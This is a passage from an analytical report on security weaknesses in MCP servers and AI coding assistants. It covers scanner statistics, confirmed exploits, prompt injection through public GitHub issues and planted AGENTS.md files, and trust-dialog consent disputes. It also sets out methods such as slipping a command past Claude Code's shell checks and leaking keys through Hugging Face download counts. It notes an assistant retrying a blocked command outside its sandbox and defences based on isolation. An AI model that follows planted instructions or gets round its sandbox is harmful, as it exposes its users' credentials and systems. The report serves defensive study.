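None of this comes close to explaining BlueRock's figure of 36.7%. If 71.4% of BlueRock's flagged servers were real by Kraishan's standard, its rate would still be 26%. The two studies would agree only if fewer than 3% of BlueRock's flags were real. Oliveira and Fiser found a similarly low share in *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro. They used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories, and only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable. If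 the same share applied to BlueRock's flags, which nobody has shown, its rate would fall to about 1.5%.

### Other counts of vulnerable servers

Kraishan cites a 2025 analysis by Hasan and colleagues that counted all types of code flaw together and found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and reported 833 as vulnerable. These totals don't give a vulnerability rate, because they looked for code flaws in only four of the registries, and only in servers whose tools their program could extract. They found 377 vulnerable servers out of 8,484 (4.44%) in the registry mcp.so, and a rate of 1.2% in another, MCP Store. The same server can appear in several registries, so the total of 833 may count some servers more than once.

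Li and Gao checked 41 of the 377 by hand and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. Applying Kraishan's correction would lower the rate for mcp.so only to about 4.0%. Li and Gao's program did better than Kraishan's, probably because it also checked whether a flaw was in the code of a tool, where a model's arguments arrive. The 833 include flaws such as code and SQL injection (hidden instructions to a database), so they are not an estimate of SSRF.

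*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, October 2026) reported 253 verified vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. Verified vulnerabilities are stronger evidence than scanner flags, but the share of servers affected can't be calculated without the number that the researchers examined. A separate study by TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, catalogued 4,982 issues, including SSRF, on 2,259 affected servers, and noted that the flaws often appear together. Both studies found about two flaws per affected server, so counting flaws instead of servers makes the problem look about twice as large.

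The security company PointGuard AI gave 67% of 36,527 servers a D or an F. These grades are hard to interpret because code security makes up only half of the score, and the company chose the weights and the boundaries between grades.

| Source | Population | Method | What counts as a finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock | More than 7,500 public servers | Scan of source code | Not defined | 36.7% for SSRF |
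| Padilla | 414 live HTTP servers | Test calls over the network | A slow reply or text typical of a metadata service | 7.0% for SSRF |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | Pattern search, with a sample checked by hand | An address fetched without a check | 1.33% for SSRF, corrected to 0.95% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Code analysis | Any general vulnerability | 7.2% |
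| Li and Gao | 8,484 servers listed on mcp.so | Code analysis, with a sample checked by hand | A vulnerability in a tool's code | 4.44% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | More than 19,000 repositories | AI search for vulnerabilities | A genuinely exploitable flaw | 4.1% of the AI's findings, not of servers |
| Divya | 118 servers | Verification by researchers | A verified vulnerability | 253 flaws; no rate |
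| PointGuard AI | 36,527 public servers | Weighted score | A grade of D or F | 67% |

Scanners disagree even about similar collections of servers. According to Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026), the July 2026 paper *Rethinking MCP Security* collected 64,611 servers and ran existing security scanners on them. The scanners flagged 96.89% as risky, but the paper describes those flags as unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

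Reported rates of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, depend heavily on the detector. Padilla flagged it on 47 of 414 servers, while Kraishan found no cases in 14,353. Padilla's live test could catch a server changing its tools during a session, which source code cannot show, but it also searched descriptions for suspicious phrases, much as Kraishan did. Such a large difference on similar text suggests that at least one of the detectors is badly calibrated.

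Kraishan's SSRF estimate is the most trustworthy because he measured and published his own error rate. At least one in a hundred servers in the official registry probably has the flaw. Padilla's test suggests the share may be several times higher among servers that accept requests from strangers, but nobody has measured that share with a test of known accuracy.

The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin says that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same SSRF flaw in their MCP servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*).

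### How many servers can a stranger reach?

A flaw in an HTTP server matters more if anyone on the internet can call the server. CloudSEK lists several counts of public servers. The security company Knostic found 1,862 through Shodan. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all let anyone see the list of internal tools without logging in. Other scans found more than 8,000 servers, and the Censys figure from May 2026 was over 21,000. The increase reflects both growing use of MCP and different search methods.

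Such counts go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary previews. The servers he rated critical lasted longer, with 32 of 41 still running.

Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. His discussion section calls these servers unauthenticated, but some used an access key or a fixed token instead, which can keep strangers out if it is strong and secret. In the one round where he counted servers whose tools anyone could call without credentials, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. The number of servers that are open in practice is probably higher, because he found that many of the fixed tokens in his advisories were predictable or empty.

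Padilla also counted 687 tools listed as able to run shell commands without a login. If they work as described, a stranger could use them to run code on the servers without exploiting a vulnerability. However, he identified them mainly from their names and descriptions and sent at most harmless test commands. He also counted tools rather than servers, so a few servers with many tools could account for much of the total.

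Kraishan's code study supports this. The most common weakness in the registry was unauthenticated network exposure, such as a server that accepts connections from other machines by default or has its login turned off. The program flagged it in 9.57% of servers, or 6.83% after correction. That is about seven times the rate for SSRF and nearly forty times the rate for command injection. Kraishan blames insecure defaults in server templates and frameworks, which developers can easily copy without noticing.

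Popularity is a poor guide to a server's security. TrendAI warns organisations not to trust social scores, and Kraishan found no overall correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings (7.5%), but the second-least popular tenth, not the least popular, had the highest (18.6%). Popular projects also tend to be larger, and larger projects had more findings.

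#### OX Security's 200,000 servers

Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports that the stdio behaviour put up to 200,000 servers at risk of complete takeover. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* repeats the number and adds that millions of agents could be at risk.

OX Security's announcement also gave a count of more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The larger figure is therefore correct only if there are roughly 28 further installations for every publicly accessible one. Companies certainly run many installations on internal networks, but nobody can count these from outside, so the total depends heavily on the assumed ratio. Even the visible installations, such as the 915 Langflow instances on Shodan, are only possible targets.

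The word "servers" is also confusing, because the machines at risk run host applications such as Langflow or Flowise, not ordinary MCP servers. The figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on the number of installations, not a measurement.

### Listings that change without notice

An exposure count describes servers on the day of the scan, and many change soon afterwards. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 registry servers that had published more than one version, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote server address. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review at the time of installation may already describe an older version.

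Kraishan reports that 40.6% of the servers changed silently, meaning that their names and identifiers stayed the same while the text or the destination changed. This is less alarming than it sounds, because every rewritten description counts as a silent change, even a corrected typo, and 36.4% of servers had their descriptions rewritten.

In the registry, 370 servers (4.2%) had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan believes that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP does not notify anyone who has already installed the server. Developers who look up the name again get the new host, while those whose configuration contains the old address keep contacting the old one. If the old host's owner later gives up the domain, someone else could register it and receive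 those connections.

The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports on OX Security's study of 15,465 indexed servers. Some had expired domains, and others ran on machines connected to the internet through consumer tunnelling services. Anyone can register an expired domain and answer the requests that clients still send to it. The study also found no vetting by the marketplaces. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the same analysis earlier, in September.

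Attackers could also take over some listings through GitHub. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, the name becomes available again after 90 days, but a registry may still link to it. An attacker who registers the name and recreates the project controls what the listing points to. Renaming an account creates a similar risk, because the old name becomes available while old links continue to redirect to the new one. In July 2025, Li and Gao found 212 listings that attackers could have taken over through deleted accounts and 304 through renamed ones. They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published in their configuration examples on mcp.so. Five still worked and could have let an attacker change the developers' public projects directly.

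The registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so none of these counts includes changes to what a tool does. Kraishan recommends that the registry record each version of those definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. He suggests that both may come from careless development. The comparison did not adjust for code size. Larger projects have more findings in his data and may well change more often, so size could explain part of the link.

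### Which attacks have really happened?

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2025-3248 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. This flaw in Langflow's code-validation function let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The following month, Trend Micro described attackers using it to install Flodrix, malware that uses infected servers to flood other machines with traffic.

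This is a confirmed attack on one of the products in OX Security's research, but the attackers submitted code directly to Langflow, without going through MCP or needing a configuration entry. The catalogue entry shows that criminals look for open Langflow servers and know how to profit from them, so they are more likely to use the later flaws too. It does not show whether they have used the stdio flaws in Langflow, Flowise or LiteLLM. A flaw could also be exploited without appearing in the catalogue, because CISA can list an attack only after somebody has noticed and reported it.

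The planted `AGENTS.md` file that Forever Security found on a customer's machine was also a real attack, this time on a coding assistant. The company's software stopped the attempted theft. The malicious skills that Snyk confirmed in public registries are also evidence of intent, but they don't show that anyone was harmed.

Most of the other incidents are demonstrations, though some involved systems in use. AIR's skill reached more than 26,000 agents, but AIR had built it to test the marketplace. OX Security ran a command on Letta's production server, and Padilla sent test requests to hundreds of other people's servers. These tests are stronger evidence than laboratory ones because they show that a flaw can be exploited in a real deployment with whatever defences it has, but they don't show how often criminals have carried out such attacks.

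Vulnerability records can contain outdated assessments of whether a flaw has been exploited. GCVE's record of the original Markdownify flaw includes CISA's exploitation rating of "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed. CISA made that assessment on 29 May 2025, about eight hours after the flaw became public. The record has changed since, most recently in August 2026, but the assessment still has its original date, so it doesn't show whether anyone attacked Markdownify in the following year.

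OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) similarly lists an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server as "Not known to be exploited". The entry appeared on 2 December 2026, the day the flaw was published, so there had been little time for anyone to notice an attack. The flaw, which scores 9.2, is in the two functions that check a web address and the IP address behind it. It affects versions from 1.1.0 up to but not including 1.2.0.

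Security companies sometimes describe possible attacks in language that suggests real ones. In a study of exposed servers, TrendAI writes that vulnerabilities in MCP servers for cloud services "have moved beyond the theoretical", and describes how attackers with stolen credentials can move through a company's cloud account. TrendAI did find cloud credentials written directly into servers' configuration files, which is a serious weakness, but the attack steps it describes are hypothetical.

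A shortage of reported SSRF attacks would be weak evidence that they are rare. A command that installs malware leaves files and processes that security software can detect, but a forged request comes from the company's own server, through a tool that routinely fetches addresses, and may leave only one line in a log. Many operators may not record which addresses their tools request. If an attacker steals cloud credentials this way and later uses them from another computer, the company may discover the misuse without learning that the credentials were stolen through an MCP server.

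## Why did so many attacks need no action by the user?

"Zero-click" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, the attack succeeds with nobody present, as when an attacker sends a request to an open Langflow server or posts a bug report that an assistant handles automatically. More often, the victim is present but only does ordinary work, such as opening a folder or asking for a summary of messages. Some attacks rely on a general approval that the victim gave earlier, perhaps months before. In others, the victim approves a specific action, but the approval prompt hides what the action will do.

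A clearer prompt would help with a hidden action, but it does nothing for a machine that nobody is watching.

| Meaning | Case | What the victim did | What the victim approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody present | Langflow with automatic login | Nothing during the attack | Nothing |
| Nobody present | Gemini CLI and Claude Code in build pipelines | Nothing during the attack | Nothing |
| Normal use | MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | Visited a web page while the tool was running | Nothing |
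| Normal use | Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | Opened a project | Nothing before the command ran |
| Normal use | Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Asked for a summary of Slack messages | Nothing before the command ran |
| Normal use | Windsurf, CVE-2026-30615 | Copied a prompt from a website and used it | Nothing |
| General or earlier approval | Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Downloaded the latest version of a project | A harmless version of the entry |
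| General or earlier approval | Claude Code, stranger's project | Opened the project | The folder |
| General or earlier approval | Claude Code, stranger's branch | Switched to the branch and opened the assistant | The folder, before the branch existed |
| Hidden action | Cursor, installation link | Opened the link | A command that had scrolled out of view |

Windsurf is the hardest case to label. OX Security calls it the only editor that needed no user interaction, because every other assistant with the same weakness required at least one approval before the model changed the MCP configuration. Yet the attack begins when the victim copies a prompt from the attacker's website. The advisory states that "the user's prompt" changes the configuration "without user interaction", which is contradictory unless "interaction" means approval.

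The Windsurf attack could accurately be called "zero-approval", because the editor never asked for approval, but not "zero-click", because the victim knowingly gave the assistant text from a stranger's site. Whether Windsurf was the only such editor depends on the date, because Cursor also started new servers without approval until its developers fixed the flaw in 2025.

Of the coding assistants in this group, only Windsurf received a CVE. According to OX Security, the other vendors did not count the weakness as a vulnerability because the user had to allow the edit, even if the user did not know what it contained.

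### How the user dropped out

Some services accepted commands from anyone who could reach them, so an attacker did not need the developer's approval. Langflow allowed this because it logged visitors in automatically, and the Inspector because its proxy was unprotected.

Coding assistants have a different problem. They do a lot at start-up, including running the commands that start a project's stdio servers. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code in which such a command ran before the developer had typed anything, even if the developer had not signed in to an account.

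Check Point had found that Claude Code could run commands and send network traffic before the user answered its trust dialog. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* lists another failure, CVE-2026-33068, from March 2026. A project's own settings could turn on a mode that skipped the dialog, so a developer could open an untrusted project without being asked whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53.

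Even when a dialog appears on time, the user's approval may also cover later changes. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all launched a changed command without asking again. The victim only had to download the latest code and open the agent. In *MCP Config Swap*, the researcher felixbillieres found that Claude Code stored only the name of an approved MCP server, so an attacker could keep the name and replace the program behind it. Anthropic closed that report, arguing that anyone who can change a project's configuration already has significant trust within the project.

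Some users also choose modes that let the assistant take some actions without asking them. The AI Now Institute's attack, which targets people who ask an assistant to check a library, worked with Claude Code in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In these modes, the product decides which actions need human approval. The user chose the mode, but both modes come with the product and the attack needed no other change to the settings, so it is hard to call this misuse.

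### Build pipelines with nobody watching

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps, such as compiling and testing code, that a service like GitHub runs whenever something happens in a project. Some projects include a coding assistant in the pipeline to sort new issues or review pull requests (proposed changes to the code). On a public project, anyone can open an issue or a pull request, so a stranger can start the assistant and write the text it reads.

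The steps run on a temporary machine called a runner. The runner often holds the project's secrets, such as the API key to which model usage is billed, a token that allows changes to the project's code, and credentials for a cloud account or for publishing new releases. An attacker who takes over a runner may be able to send malicious code to everyone who uses the software.

In a pipeline, an assistant runs in headless mode, with no screen and no person to answer a prompt. Its makers therefore have to decide in advance what happens whenever it would normally ask the user.

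#### Google's Gemini CLI advisory

Google set Gemini CLI to automatically trust the folder it ran in when in headless mode, and to load settings and environment variables from that folder, according to the company's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026). If a pipeline reviews pull requests, the folder may contain a stranger's version of the project. The stranger could add environment variables that made Gemini CLI run a command.

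This attack did not require tricking the model, and the sandbox did not stop it. Novee Security, one of two companies whose researchers the advisory credits, wrote that the command ran directly on the host before the agent's sandbox had started (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw had no CVE at that point. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* that it later became CVE-2026-12537 and that it was in the code that launches the sandbox container.

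The advisory also covers a flaw in Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode, which approves every action automatically. An operator could give the program a list of permitted shell commands, but in this mode it ignored the details of the list, so permitting only a command that prints text permitted every command. This attack does depend on the model, which has to follow instructions that a stranger plants in an issue. Google had recommended a strict list for pipelines that sort public issues, so operators who followed its advice were less protected than they believed.

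Google scored the advisory 10.0, the maximum, because the attack is easy, works over the network, needs no account or user interaction, and can cause damage beyond Gemini CLI. The score does not show that the two flaws affect only headless runs. Developers who used Gemini CLI interactively were not exposed to them.

Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* demonstrates such an attack, which combined the ignored list with a leaked credentials file to get from a public GitHub issue to editor access on a Google Cloud project. An editor can change most of what the project contains.

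Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action (a ready-made pipeline step) contain the fixes. The list of permitted commands now applies in the automatic mode too. Headless runs now need explicit trust before they load a folder's settings, so existing pipelines stop loading their project settings until the operator sets a variable that declares the folder trusted. Google tells operators who handle only trusted input to set the variable, and those who handle strangers' input to harden the pipeline first. An operator in a hurry to fix a broken pipeline can set the variable without hardening the pipeline, which restores the old automatic trust.

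#### Novee Security's findings

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a careless customer. A single GitHub issue from an account with no rights in the repository was enough for an attack.

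The attack on Claude Code took three attempts, and Anthropic patched each of the first two before the next. At first, Claude Code ran 23 checks on every shell command. The checks skipped any text in single quotes, because the shell treats it as plain data. But one of Git's options takes the name of a program to run, so a command hidden inside the quotes passed all 23 checks, and Git then ran it.

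After Anthropic removed the assistant's shell access, Meged got secrets out through commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data. The last route used the download counts published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attack encoded an API key in those counts one character at a time, presumably with a different download for each character. The attacker could then read the key from a public page without receiving any message from the runner.

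Only the Hugging Face route has a CVE (CVE-2026-54316), which Claude Code 2.1.163 fixes. Anthropic scored it 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, while the US vulnerability database lists it at 9.1 under version 3.1. 송 cautions that the two scales are not directly comparable. Anthropic also pointed out that the attacker must first get untrusted content into Claude Code's context. That is a real obstacle on a laptop, but anyone can do it in a pipeline that answers public issues by opening an issue.

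OpenAI's pipeline ran Codex twice in the same folder. Meged had the first run write an `AGENTS.md` file, which the second, more privileged run loaded as instructions. OpenAI now keeps the two runs in separate jobs, and its guidance describes instruction files in a repository as untrusted input. OpenAI maintains that the sandbox worked as documented.

Witts's statement that all the vulnerabilities have been patched overstates the fix for Codex. OpenAI repaired its own pipeline and documentation, but there is no new version for anyone else to install. Underhill (2026) warns in *Black Hat 2026* that other organisations that run Codex in several stages may still have the problem.

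Meged found a common cause in the harness, the program that connects the model to the outside world. One part of the harness marks something as safe, and a later part with more privileges relies on that mark. For example, quoted text is safe for the shell but not for Git. Similarly, a restricted run can safely write a file in the work folder, but it may not be safe for a privileged run to act on that file. A person watching may notice an odd command at the second step, but a pipeline continues without that check.

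#### Other attacks on the Claude Code pipeline

Others besides Novee Security found such flaws. On 1 June the security researcher RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, described how a single GitHub issue could compromise any repository that used Claude Code's GitHub workflow, including Anthropic's own. Four days later Microsoft (2026) reported that the same GitHub Action could expose a pipeline's secrets when it read untrusted issues. RyotaK adds that attackers had exploited variants of these misconfigurations before the article came out. Few of the attacks on coding assistants come with evidence of real exploitation, so pipelines are a more urgent concern than most of the attacks demonstrated on laptops.

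Attackers can also use MCP. The GitHub Action switched on every MCP server that a project defined, so an attack needed only a pull request with one extra configuration file. When Adversa AI tried this on its own test repository, its collection server received all of the runner's environment variables, including a planted fake secret, within seconds of the pipeline starting.

Adversa AI describes the attack as needing no human. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* rates the same weakness as only medium severity and describes a version that a privileged user must trigger. Both descriptions can be right, because each project's owner decides what starts the pipeline. Even when a team member has to request the review, that person never sees a trust dialog.

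### Does trusting a folder mean agreeing to what it runs?

Anthropic's statement that an attack on Claude Code was "working as designed" drew attention in the same week as Black Hat. The statement was a reply to Kevin Breen, whose findings Immersive Labs published on 6 August, not to Novee Security. It concerned a case in which a developer was at the keyboard.

Suppose the maintainer of an open-source project starts using Claude Code and, reasonably, tells it to trust the project's folder. Months later, a stranger submits a pull request. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch and opens Claude Code to review it. The branch contains an MCP configuration file with the stranger's command in it, and Claude Code immediately runs that command with the maintainer's privileges.

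Anthropic replied that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything later checked out into it, including other branches, and that VS Code's Workspace Trust works the same way. The trust prompt is therefore not meant to protect against a malicious branch in a trusted repository. Immersive Labs agrees that the design works this way but objects to it, because trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes to it.

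Anthropic's rule suits a private project where only colleagues can add branches. On a public project, the maintainer switches to the branch to find out whether the change is acceptable, so it makes little sense to trust the branch beforehand. The comparison with VS Code explains where the rule came from, but Marzouk's IDEsaster research had already shown that rules inherited from ordinary editors can become dangerous once an assistant is added.

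Breen reports seeing no further prompt, and Anthropic's reply did not dispute this. The reason is also unclear, because according to Anthropic's documentation, servers in a project's MCP configuration have their own approval prompt, except in some sessions.

#### One keypress in four tools

Adversa AI had raised the question of consent three months earlier, on 7 May. Its attack uses a repository that the developer has never trusted before. One file in the repository defines an MCP server, and another contains a setting that approves it. When the developer opens the project in Claude Code and presses Enter to accept the trust dialog, Claude Code loads both files and starts the server without a second prompt, because the repository's own setting has already approved it.

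The company found that three other command-line assistants let a project start its own servers after the same single keypress. The assistants' dialogs differ a good deal.

| Tool | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

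Anthropic declined the report. In its view, the dialog is the security boundary, and anyone who accepts it consents to the whole project configuration. Running a command before the dialog would be a flaw, as in CVE-2025-59536, but running one afterwards is intended. Adversa AI treated this as a shared convention rather than a bug in each product, so it records no equivalent answer from the other three vendors.

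Anthropic's case has some merit beyond self-interest. Developers trust a project because they intend to build and test it, and a malicious project can attack them when they do, even without an MCP server. A single boundary is also easier to understand than a series of prompts, which people may learn to dismiss. However, the developer may have opened the project only to find out what it does, as with Cursor and the planted `git.exe`.

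Adversa AI objects that users cannot tell what they allow by trusting a folder, though it does not contest Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog included a warning that the project's MCP file could run code, and it let users trust the folder with MCP switched off. The newer dialog contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and does not offer that option.

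The company overstates its point when it writes that the dialog no longer mentions code execution, because the text it quotes states that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" is misleading, though, since an MCP server is not confined to the folder. A developer could accept the dialog believing that keys and other projects elsewhere on the disk were safe.

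Claude Code's treatment of another setting also supports Adversa AI's argument. If a project tries to turn off permission prompts for the assistant's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with the exit option preselected. It shows no such warning when a project approves its own MCP servers, although those servers start immediately, without any decision by the model. Anthropic answered that the settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. That explains why the two could differ, but not why users get less information about the more direct danger.

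#### When the prompt is wrong

Vendors have sometimes acknowledged that the wording of a prompt matters. *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration*, a forum post, lists a September 2025 Anthropic advisory for an unclear warning, which the company patched. Issuing a security advisory for an unclear warning implies that accepting a prompt does not always amount to consent.

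Google made a similar correction in 2025. According to iTnews' *Google's Gemini CLI agent could run malicious code silently*, Sam Cox of the security company Tracebit had found that Gemini CLI could silently run malicious commands while a user inspected untrusted code. Cox blamed "misleading UX" (user experience), among other causes. The attacker put a long run of blank space before the harmful part of a command. ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool* reports that version 0.1.14 shows the commands it is trying to run and requires explicit approval for suspicious ones. Google also said that its security model centres on sandboxing, which users could decline.

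Some prompts have misidentified what the user was approving. Hyrax (2026) discusses a case found by the security company Wiz in which the prompt showed a harmless project file, but the assistant would write to the file that controls who can log in to the machine over SSH. The project file was a symbolic link, a file that points to another one. Anthropic said that Claude Code began warning about such links in February 2026, before Wiz's report. In a later attack on Cursor that Adversa AI calls DeepJack, a link opens an installation dialog for an MCP server, and the command is long enough to scroll out of view. These users cannot reasonably be said to have consented to what ran, since even a careful reader would have been misinformed.

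#### Do users understand what they approve?

The folder dialogs are harder to judge because their text is vague rather than false. Adversa AI says that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, and Weizman of Forever Security said much the same about "Trust" buttons. Both claims are plausible, but neither source gives measurements. Immersive Labs adds that anyone who refuses to trust the folder cannot use Claude Code there, so a click may show only that the developer wanted to start work.

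The closest available data is about a different prompt. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the command in a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in such files across 1,994 public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Few people would publish a password on purpose, so many of these users evidently did not realise what their approval had stored, or that the file would be shared with the code. The count does not show whether they understood what the command would do, and it leaves out everyone who approved commands without leaking anything.

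Listing the servers, as Gemini CLI does, gives users more information, but attackers choose the servers' names. The malicious server in Breen's demonstration was called "playwright", after a popular browser-testing tool, and would have looked ordinary in any list. Adversa AI tested whether its attack worked in each of the four tools but did not test whether people were less likely to accept the more informative dialogs.

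## What reduces the risk, and how well does it work?

Patches fix flaws one at a time, and several of the fixes in Flowise, Cursor and mcp-atlassian could be bypassed. Broader measures can also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. The most useful is isolation, in which the operating system restricts what a program can read, change or connect to, regardless of the model's output.

There is little evidence of how much any of these measures lowers the success rate of attacks. Vendors document what their protections block, but not how many attacks succeed with and without them. Published attack rates don't show this either. Liu and colleagues switched off all approvals in their tests of Cursor and Copilot. In Forever Security's test, Codex downloaded a package from the internet, which requires the user's approval by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The test probably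 ran with looser settings, or the user approved the download, so its high success rate does not show how well the defaults work.

### Which assistants isolate commands by default?

Codex, Cursor and the code editor Zed now run shell commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot also have sandboxes, but the developer has to turn them on. Cursor's recommended default, Auto-review, dates from 29 May 2026 (*Run Modes*), and Zed switched on its sandbox for all users in version 1.14. GitHub (2026) released Copilot's local sandbox as a public preview in June.

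| Assistant | Sandbox on by default? | Internet access inside the sandbox | Reading files outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Off | Allowed almost anywhere |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Limited to common development sites | Allowed |
| Zed | Yes | Off | Not among the default restrictions |
| Claude Code | No | Asks about each new site | Allowed, including credential files |
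| Copilot's command-line version | No | On | Mostly blocked |

These defaults protect against different steps of an attack. OpenAI lets Codex read files almost anywhere but keeps its commands off the internet. For Copilot's sandbox, GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* lists most of the home folder as blocked and outgoing internet access as allowed. A malicious command could find a cloud key under Codex but would have nowhere to send it, while under Copilot it could send data out but probably couldn't read the key.

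Most of these sandboxes cover only some of what an assistant runs. Claude Code's file-editing tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside its sandbox, and Anthropic states that the hooks and servers have the developer's full access. Zed's sandbox also leaves out MCP servers. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that developers can configure the editor to sandbox them. This gap is serious for the stdio flaws because the host starts the attacker's command as an MCP server.

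Sandboxing the whole assistant covers what a narrower sandbox leaves exposed. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the assistant in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program when it runs unattended. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most work to set up. The sandbox program takes little work but is still in beta.

Even a virtual machine does not make the assistant's output safe. Docker's *Default security posture* says that an agent in Docker's sandbox can still change build scripts and Git hooks in the project folder, and that the changes appear on the developer's machine immediately. Zed gives the example of a build file that an assistant writes inside a sandbox. When the developer later builds the program in an ordinary terminal, the file's code runs with full access. The developer has to review such changes before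 they run, or build the project in isolation too.

Isolation has also failed outright, once because a command ran before the sandbox had started and once because the assistant retried a blocked command outside the sandbox. Claude Code usually asks before such a retry, but a saved approval for a command also covers running it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

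The main drawback of sandboxing is incompatibility with some programs. Docker and most database clients do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS neither does Git over SSH. Developers can exempt such programs, which then run with full access. Sandboxing also reduces interruptions, because a command that cannot do much harm needs less supervision. Anthropic promises "drastically fewer permission prompts".

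### Limiting credentials and outgoing connections

A sandbox that lets code read the whole disk does not protect the keys on it. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name each file or environment variable.

Claude Code and Copilot can also mask a credential. The sandboxed command receives only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real credential in requests to approved sites. An attacker who steals the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere, but a malicious command can still send requests to an approved site, and the proxy will authenticate them. Copilot's masking does not cover credential files, and approving a command to run outside the sandbox gives that command the real credentials.

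Restricting outgoing connections makes stolen data harder to send. Cursor's default list of permitted sites includes GitHub, Google's APIs and the main package registries, which many projects need. Anthropic warns that permitting a site as broad as GitHub can let attackers steal data, since they can have accounts there too. The theft through Hugging Face's download counts showed that a site may leak data even if it doesn't accept uploads. A short list of sites that the project needs is safer, but somebody has to maintain it, and builds fail when an entry is missing.

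Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, limits the damage if a key leaks. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that servers start with permission for low-risk reading and ask for more when a task needs it. A thief can do much less with a key that expires soon and can read only one storage folder than with an administrator's key. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex goes further and removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. This protects the secrets well, but the agent cannot do tasks that need them.

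### Configuration files that the model cannot edit

The 2025 attacks on Cursor and Copilot, and the later one on Windsurf, depended on the model changing a settings file. Vendors now protect many of these files. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to MCP configuration, hooks and its own settings, and no permission rule can override this. Codex makes its `.codex` settings folder and Git's folder read-only. Cursor's *Agent Security* says the user must approve edits to configuration files.

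Protection works best when the operating system enforces it. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that the editor's approval prompt for sensitive files is not guaranteed to stop shell commands from changing them, and that automatic approval modes can bypass the prompt. A sandbox rule, by contrast, applies to a command and every process it starts. Sandboxing causes only minor problems, mostly an occasional Git merge that fails because it needs to replace a protected file.

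Some files remain open to attack. In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation described `.codex` as protected only when the folder already exists, a gap similar to Cursor's in 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists `AGENTS.md` as protected, although Meged's attack on OpenAI's pipeline relied on that file. Developers often want the assistant to update `AGENTS.md`, so blocking all edits would be inconvenient.

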